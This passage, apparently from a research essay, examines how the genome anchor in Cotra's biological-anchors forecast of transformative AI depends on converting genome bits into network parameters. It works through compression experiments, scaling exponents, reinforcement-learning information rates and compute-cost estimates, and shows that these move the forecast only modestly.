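A control experiment fits Byrnes's analogy better. Shuffling the generated weights destroyed the wiring but kept the overall mix of large and small values. Accuracy fell to chance, but the network then learned markedly faster than usual. A few numbers could describe the mix of values, so in this case a tiny amount of information greatly helped learning, much as a well-chosen hyperparameter does.

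### How far to trust the ratios

The 322-fold figure depends on using a large network for an easy task. A digit classifier with no hidden layer has 7,850 parameters and usually classifies about 92% of digits correctly. A generator of 1,973 parameters is only about four times smaller than that. The small HalfCheetah network, which had less redundancy, compressed far less in the main experiment.

Shuvaev and colleagues argue that the method can achieve much higher compression on large networks. Neuron labels lengthen very slowly as the number of neurons increases, so the smallest possible generator also grows very slowly. For 1e10 neurons, a label needs 34 bits instead of 10. One of the generators from the digit experiment would then grow from 951 parameters to about 2,400, and it could assign a strength to 1e20 pairs of neurons, though nearly all networks made this way would be useless. The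 practical limit on the ratio of connections to generator parameters therefore comes from the quality of the resulting network, not the length of the labels, and nobody has measured that limit for anything like a brain.

A brain would need a far higher compression ratio than any in these experiments. Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that even listing only the connections that exist in the cortex would take about 260 terabytes. According to the laboratory's press release, reprinted by SciTechDaily, the genome achieves 400,000-fold compression, which technology can't yet match. The best BeamRider result is less than a hundredth of that.

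The method doesn't reduce the amount of training either. In the digit experiment, each of the 500 rounds used 10,000 images, or 5 million in total, while the ordinary network needed about 20 passes through 60,000 images, or 1.2 million. For CIFAR-10, the 500 rounds came to 5,000 passes through the dataset. Under Cotra's literal version of the anchor, a network with few parameters should need fewer examples. These results don't support that, although the researchers weren't trying to save data.

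### Later work on generated networks

Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, trained a generator directly, without first training the weights it generates for the large network. The large network's task was to read a string of zeros and ones and report whether the last few digits contained an odd or even number of ones. The network is a chain of identical modules, with one more module for each extra digit it has to remember. The generator produces the connections between modules, and ordinary training sets the rest.

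When they trained those connections directly, the number of parameters grew in proportion to the number of modules and to the square of the module size. The generator's parameter count stayed nearly constant as they added modules. We estimate from their published dimensions that a network with 39 modules of 80 neurons has about 243,000 connections between modules, roughly 80 times the generator's 3,000 or so parameters. With modules of 20 neurons, the ratio is only about 8.

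Hamidi and colleagues report that the generator learns more efficiently, but they define efficiency as the difficulty of the task solved per trained parameter. A smaller generator scores higher on that measure even if it needs as many examples. So it still isn't clear whether training a generator takes less data.

They also found that the generated connections were very similar from one module to the next, while directly trained connections were uncorrelated. This similarity matters for counting parameters, because 38 near-copies of one set of connections don't hold 38 times as much information. When the researchers added random noise to the connections, generated networks with small modules lost less accuracy than directly trained ones.

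*Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (2026) gives the generator the neurons' positions and the network's age, so a single generator can produce the wiring for every stage of growth. Optimizing it at a few ages was typically enough for good performance at all of them, including the ages skipped during optimization. A fixed code can therefore produce networks of several sizes, and we can't infer a network's size from the length of its code.

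Other researchers have used less precise rules, which may be closer to biology. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes work by Stöckl, Lang and Maass in which evolution adjusted only the probability that one type of cell connects to another. The resulting networks could control movement without learning. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version of the genomic bottleneck that encodes a range of likely strengths for each connection instead of an exact value. It treats the genome as a compressed form of both innate behaviour and the mechanisms of learning, which seems more plausible than either alone.

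### One genome, two parameter counts

If the genome acts as a generator, the generator has G × f / b parameters, as before, and the network it produces has that many times the compression ratio. This table applies the ratios from Shuvaev and colleagues to the whole genome, first at Cotra's 8 bits per parameter and then at the 3.6 bits that Morris and colleagues measured.

| Experiment | Compression | Generated weights at 8 bits | Orders from 7.5e8 | Generated weights at 3.6 bits | Orders from 7.5e8 |
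|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 1× | 7.5e8 | 0 | 1.7e9 | +0.35 |
| HalfCheetah | 4.9× | 3.7e9 | +0.69 | 8.2e9 | +1.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92× | 6.9e10 | +1.96 | 1.5e11 | +2.31 |
| Digits, 94% accuracy | 322× | 2.4e11 | +2.51 | 5.4e11 | +2.85 |
| Digits, 79% accuracy | 1,038× | 7.8e11 | +3.02 | 1.7e12 | +3.36 |
| BeamRider | 3,570× | 2.7e12 | +3.55 | 6.0e12 | +3.90 |

If only a tenth of the genome matters, every count falls tenfold. Even the largest entry is 50 times smaller than the 3e14 parameters in Cotra's neural network anchor.

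The same ratios can also look like very low conversion rates. If each of the digit generator's 1,973 parameters takes 16 bits, the large network needs 0.05 bits per weight. Dividing the genome's size in bits by 0.05 gives 1.2e11 parameters, but as with SubLoRA, these are generated weights.

P in Cotra's formula is the number of parameters that training adjusts, so which of the two counts to use depends on the training method. Hamidi and colleagues adjust the generator, so the smaller count applies to the connections between modules. Shuvaev and colleagues adjust every weight in the large network before compressing it, so the larger count describes their training better. They acknowledge that evolution doesn't work this way, because it can't copy an animal's learned synapses back into its genome.

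The genome anchor should therefore use the generator's parameter count, because the anchor is supposed to measure evolution's search, which changed the genome and selected among the brains that grew from it. The generated weights belong to the part of the system that can keep changing during a lifetime. It makes more sense to estimate their number from the number of synapses in a brain, as the neural network anchor does, than to multiply the size of the genome by a ratio from a video game experiment.

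## What a different parameter count does to the forecast

The genome can convert to between tens of millions and tens of billions of parameters, but the parameter count P affects the forecast only through the computation needed for training. This effect is fairly weak in the genome anchor because the running speed F and the horizon length H don't depend on P. Only the number of training examples changes, in proportion to P^α.

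If α is 0.8, multiplying the parameter count by 8 multiplies the FLOP required by 8^0.8 = 5.3, or 0.72 orders of magnitude, compared with a factor of 8 if α is 1. The table applies both values of α to some of the earlier parameter counts, starting from the anchor's median of 3e33 FLOP for 7.5e8 parameters.

| Basis | P | Training FLOP, α = 0.8 | Orders from 3e33 | Training FLOP, α = 1 | Orders from 3e33 |
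|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the genome, 8 bits | 7.5e7 | 4.8e32 | −0.80 | 3e32 | −1.00 |
| A tenth of the genome, 3.6 bits | 1.7e8 | 9e32 | −0.52 | 6.7e32 | −0.65 |
| Whole genome, 3.6 bits | 1.7e9 | 5.7e33 | +0.28 | 6.7e33 | +0.35 |
| Whole genome, 2 bits | 3e9 | 9.1e33 | +0.48 | 1.2e34 | +0.60 |
| Whole genome, 1 bit | 6e9 | 1.6e34 | +0.72 | 2.4e34 | +0.90 |
| Whole genome, 0.17 bits | 3.6e10 | 6.6e34 | +1.34 | 1.4e35 | +1.68 |

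A change in model size affects the neural network anchors more than the genome anchor. Under the neural network anchors, a model that uses more FLOP per subjective second also has more parameters, so ten times the FLOP per subjective second means roughly a hundred times the training FLOP, as Cotra notes.

### Whether data grows in proportion to parameters

Cotra's α of 0.8 relied heavily on a 2020 study of language models. In 2022 DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. For a fixed amount of computation, the best results came from increasing parameters and data in equal proportion, which makes α equal to 1. DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same computation as its earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, but four times the data. Chinchilla did better on a wide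 range of tasks.

In the forum post *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2022) shared the result and asked what it meant for Cotra's forecast. Jacob Hilton replied that if, for example, a transformative model is 100,000 times larger than current models, it needs ten times more computation than the old rule predicted, because 100,000^0.2 = 10. That would delay the forecast by a few years.

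As nostalgebraist explains, a cheaper way to train good models can delay Cotra's forecast even though it ought to bring transformative AI closer. Her method fixes the size of the model in advance, so if a model of that size turns out to need more data, the method gives a later date, although a smaller model might now do the same job.

Hilton's example applies to the neural network anchors, whose 3e14 parameters are far beyond anything DeepMind tested. The genome anchor's 7.5e8 parameters are within the tested range, so changing the exponent matters less and may even have the opposite effect. If the two rules agree at 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3, raising the exponent from 0.8 to 1 increases the data for 3e14 parameters by a factor of 4.4 but cuts the data for 7.5e8 parameters to a third.

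If α changes from 0.8 to 1, K has to change too. Changing α alone would mistakenly multiply the genome anchor's requirement by 60.

More recent work supports an α near 1 but leaves K less certain. Let a and b be the exponents for parameters N and data D in the standard loss formula. If computation is proportional to N × D, the lowest loss comes from increasing D as N^(a/b), so equal exponents give α = 1. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) describe near-equal exponents as common in practice. They also show that if every training run uses the same number of tokens per parameter, near-equal exponents make the parameter and data terms shrink at almost the same rate, so a fit can't reliably separate their contributions to the loss. Confidence intervals for the terms' coefficients, which help determine K, widen by around an order of magnitude.

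All of this concerns predicting the next token. Nobody has measured α for examples that last several subjective years, so both columns of the table are extrapolations.

### The mouse test

Cotra's main evidence against the genome anchor is a cost estimate that depends on P. She estimates the 2020 cost of training a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. A person takes some hours to learn a game, so she sets the horizon at one subjective hour. She guesses that the model must be larger than a bee's brain but can be smaller than a mouse's, with at least 3e9 parameters and 1e11 FLOP per subjective second.

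For an ordinary network of that size, her formula gives 2e25 FLOP, or $200 million at about 1e17 FLOP per dollar. (The printed calculation has 1e11 where the parameter count should be, but the answer matches 3e9.) She isn't surprised that nobody had spent that much on something with so little commercial value.

If the genome anchor were right, the training should depend on the size of the mouse genome instead, which also gives 7.5e8 parameters. Cotra assumes one hour-long example per parameter:

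1e11 × 3,600 × 7.5e8 = 2.7e23 FLOP

She puts the cost at $2.25 million, although her round price per FLOP would make it $2.7 million. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program and the largest training run of 2019, cost about $1 million. If the anchor were right, somebody should already have built the game-learning model at such prices, but attempts at this kind of learning had not reached that level.

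Her cost estimate rises from $2.25 million to $5 million at 3.6 bits per parameter, and to $18 million at one bit per parameter. A large laboratory could easily have paid $5 million, so that figure hardly weakens her argument. The $18 million figure weakens it more, because it was far above what anyone was known to have spent on training a game-playing model. If only a tenth of the genome matters, the cost at 3.6 bits per parameter falls to $500,000, which strengthens her argument.

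The assumption of one example per parameter affects the result much more than the conversion rate does. For the ordinary network, Cotra used 1,700 × P^0.8 examples, which is about 22 per parameter. Here are both tests under each assumption, scaled from the costs she published:

| P | Basis | One example per parameter | 1,700 × P^0.8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7e8 | A tenth of the genome, 3.6 bits | $0.5 million | $20 million |
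| 7.5e8 | Whole genome, 8 bits | $2.25 million | $66 million |
| 1.7e9 | Whole genome, 3.6 bits | $5 million | $125 million |
| 3e9 | Whole genome, 2 bits, or Cotra's ordinary network | $9 million | $200 million |
| 6e9 | Whole genome, 1 bit | $18 million | $350 million |

Under the same data rule, the genome version takes a third as much training compute as the ordinary network, not a ninetieth. At 2 bits per parameter, the mouse genome converts to 3e9 parameters, the same as the ordinary network, so the test can't distinguish the two anchors. The absence of such models in 2020 was therefore weak evidence against the genome anchor, unless a genome-like model would for some reason need far less data per parameter.

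Using 1,700 for K also raises the estimated cost of the tests. The genome anchor's median implies a K of around 150, at which the ordinary network would cost about $18 million and the genome version about $6 million. If those figures are right, the absence of the game-learner is evidence against both anchors, or at least against the guess that 3e9 parameters and one-hour examples are enough.

### When the genome limits the number of long examples

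Cotra finds the anchor more plausible when the network is an ordinary one and the genome only limits how many of its examples must last for years. In that case it seems roundabout to convert bits to parameters and then parameters to examples. If training has to supply the genome's 6e9 bits through long examples, the calculation is simply:

Long examples = G × f / bits learned per example

The FLOP no longer depends on the bits per parameter or on α. It is now proportional to the functional fraction f, so leaving out nine-tenths of the genome cuts it by a factor of ten.

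Cotra's median implies a rate of about 3 bits per long example, since it uses about 2e9 examples for 6e9 bits. A learner could get 3 bits from a score with eight equally likely levels, given at the end of each subjective life of about five years.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) considers how many bits a model can get from reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program marks each one right or wrong. Because the model produced the solutions itself, all the useful information is in the marks, which supply at most one bit each, and less when the result is predictable. A model that is right 91% of the time gets at most 0.44 bits from each mark.

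Morris and colleagues tested how small a change to a model could capture what it learns. They froze a language model with about 7 billion parameters and trained only 13 numbers, 208 bits at 16 bits each, which a fixed random formula turned into changes throughout the network. Reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems raised the model's score from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers on worked solutions raised it only to 83%. The researchers suggest that a model learning from worked solutions has to absorb every detail of them, because nothing marks which details matter.

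*LoRA Without Regret*, John Schulman's 2025 study of adapters, found that an adapter at its smallest ordinary setting, about 3 million parameters for an 8-billion-parameter model, can match training the whole network. This makes sense for reinforcement learning, because 3 million parameters can store about 10 million bits at 3.6 bits each, far more than a modest number of right-or-wrong marks can supply.

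The 13-parameter experiment gives a worked example. Training went through 7,500 problems three times, with four solutions each time:

7,500 × 3 × 4 = 90,000 marks

208 bits ÷ 90,000 marks ≈ 0.0023 bits per mark

In a harder set of tests, training just 196 parameters captured 87% of the gain from training the whole network. At 16 bits each, those parameters hold 3,136 bits. The run made three passes through 8,523 problems, with eight solutions marked per problem each time. That is about 205,000 marks, or 0.015 bits per mark.

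Suppose that each of the anchor's long examples ends in a single mark. With F × H at 1.6e24 FLOP per example, these rates give:

| Bits learned per example | Long examples, whole genome | Training FLOP | Orders from 3e33 | Orders, a tenth of the genome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (implied by Cotra's median) | 2e9 | 3e33 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 1 (most a right-or-wrong mark can supply) | 6e9 | 1e34 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
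| 0.015 (196 parameters) | 3.9e11 | 6e35 | +2.3 | +1.3 |
| 0.0023 (13 parameters) | 2.6e12 | 4e36 | +3.1 | +2.1 |

The last two rows shouldn't count for much. The marks in the first experiment could have supplied tens of thousands of bits, but the model improved with only 208 because it already knew most of the mathematics. Morris and colleagues mention evidence that this family of models had seen similar problems. Their paper also lists an 88% score for the untrained model, taken from another study, so some of the 15-point gain may come from learning how to present an answer. A model that had to learn everything a genome encodes would presumably use more of the information in each reward.

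The limit of one bit per mark is more useful. It puts the requirement at about three times Cotra's median if the whole genome matters, and at a third of her median if a tenth does. But over a life of several years, human feedback or text to predict could supply thousands of bits instead of one, and the genome's share of the training would then take little compute. These possibilities span a much wider range than the conversion rates do, so on this version of the anchor it matters little whether a parameter stands for two bits or eight.

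### From FLOP to years

A higher FLOP requirement delays the forecast date until cheaper computation, larger budgets and better algorithms together make up the difference. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) lists Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025: the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, spending on the largest training run doubles about every 2.5 years, and better algorithms halve the FLOP requirement every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor.

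If falling hardware prices double the compute a dollar buys every 2.5 years, and better algorithms double what that compute achieves every 3 years for the genome anchor, the two together gain 1/2.5 + 1/3 = 0.73 doublings a year, or 0.22 orders of magnitude. Growth in spending raises this to 0.34 orders of magnitude a year. An eightfold increase in P adds 0.72 orders of magnitude to the compute required, which delays the anchor by 0.72 / 0.34 = 2.1 years, or by 3.3 years if budgets stay flat.

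| Basis | Orders of FLOP, α = 0.8 | Years, price and algorithms only | Years, with growing budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the genome, 8 bits | −0.80 | −3.6 | −2.3 |
| A tenth of the genome, 3.6 bits | −0.52 | −2.4 | −1.5 |
| Whole genome, 3.6 bits | +0.28 | +1.3 | +0.8 |
| Whole genome, 2 bits | +0.48 | +2.2 | +1.4 |
| Whole genome, 1 bit | +0.72 | +3.3 | +2.1 |
| Whole genome, 0.17 bits | +1.34 | +6.1 | +3.9 |

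We can also estimate when a training run would reach the genome anchor. Cotra expected a $1 billion training run by 2025, which would buy 3.8e27 FLOP at her updated price of 3.8e18 FLOP per dollar. By then, better algorithms would have lowered the genome anchor's requirement from 3e33 FLOP to about 9e32, leaving a gap of 5.4 orders of magnitude. If the gap shrinks by 0.34 orders of magnitude a year, it closes around 2041, or around 2043 with one parameter per bit.

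The genome anchor has a weight of only 10% in the full forecast, so a simple weighted average moves by about two and a half months. The forecast's median doesn't have to move in proportion to the weights, but the probability by any given year also changes little. If the anchor's requirement follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, a shift of 0.72 orders changes the anchor's own probability by at most 14 percentage points and the overall probability by at most 1.4 points. Even going from certainty that the genome anchor has been met to certainty that it hasn't would change the overall probability by only 10 points. For comparison, Cotra's model gave a 46% chance that the computation would be attainable by 2050.

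Other inputs can move the date by decades. Hadshar replaced several of Cotra's inputs with forecasts from a 2022 tournament on existential risk. The forecasts came from superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier prediction contests. They expected the price of computation to halve only every 4.1 years and spending to double every 8.4 years. Their inputs moved the median date from 2050 to about 2090, and the slower growth in spending was the largest cause.

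### Later assessments of the forecast

By August 2022, Cotra had moved her own median to 2040, and none of the main reasons she gives in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) involve the size of the genome. She had previously pictured a transformative model as one that could do almost everything a remote worker does, particularly scientific research. She now thought that automating most of machine learning research would be enough, because the resulting systems could speed up the development of better ones.

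She also no longer thought the first transformative models would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, because a model trained on short programming tasks might speed up AI research without that ability. She hadn't seen much evidence that training models to learn that efficiently took less compute than she had assumed.

Shortening H would undermine the genome anchor more than any revision of P, because efficient learning was the reason for the anchor's long horizons. Going from five subjective years to one subjective hour would cut the requirement by a factor of about 44,000, or 4.6 orders of magnitude, while using one parameter per bit instead of one per byte raises it by 0.72 orders of magnitude.

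Some people who otherwise liked the report gave the genome anchor no weight. One commentator, who had adopted the report's timelines because they agreed with his own model, wrote that he ignores the anchor completely. He thought the neural network anchors had a much better structure and were more likely to be right.

According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), two later forecasting models, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, determined the training computation for human-level AI in the same way as Cotra and added the effect of AI systems automating AI research. Any error in her estimate of that computation could therefore have carried over to them, although the genome anchor would account for only a small part of it.

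Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective reports that the choice of anchors barely affects the forecast. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same result. On that evidence, neither removing the genome anchor nor multiplying its parameter count by eight would change the forecast much.

The retrospective uses a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who checked the forecasts of Cotra and Davidson against Epoch AI's data. Both forecasts were fairly accurate on spending and the price of computation, but they didn't account for training runs getting longer. The largest error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra had said was the component she had spent the least time on. Her main source was a study of how much less computation it took each year to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Later research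 found that algorithms improve much more slowly on easy tasks like this than on the hardest ones, where there is more room for improvement.

With all these factors combined, the forecasts projected that effective computation would grow 3.6-fold a year, but the measured growth was 10.7-fold. The difference is 0.47 orders of magnitude a year, so within about 18 months the accumulated difference exceeded the entire effect of using one parameter per bit. At the measured rate, an eightfold increase in P delays the anchor by only about eight months. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth figures into Davidson's model, the estimated date for human-level AI was 2030.
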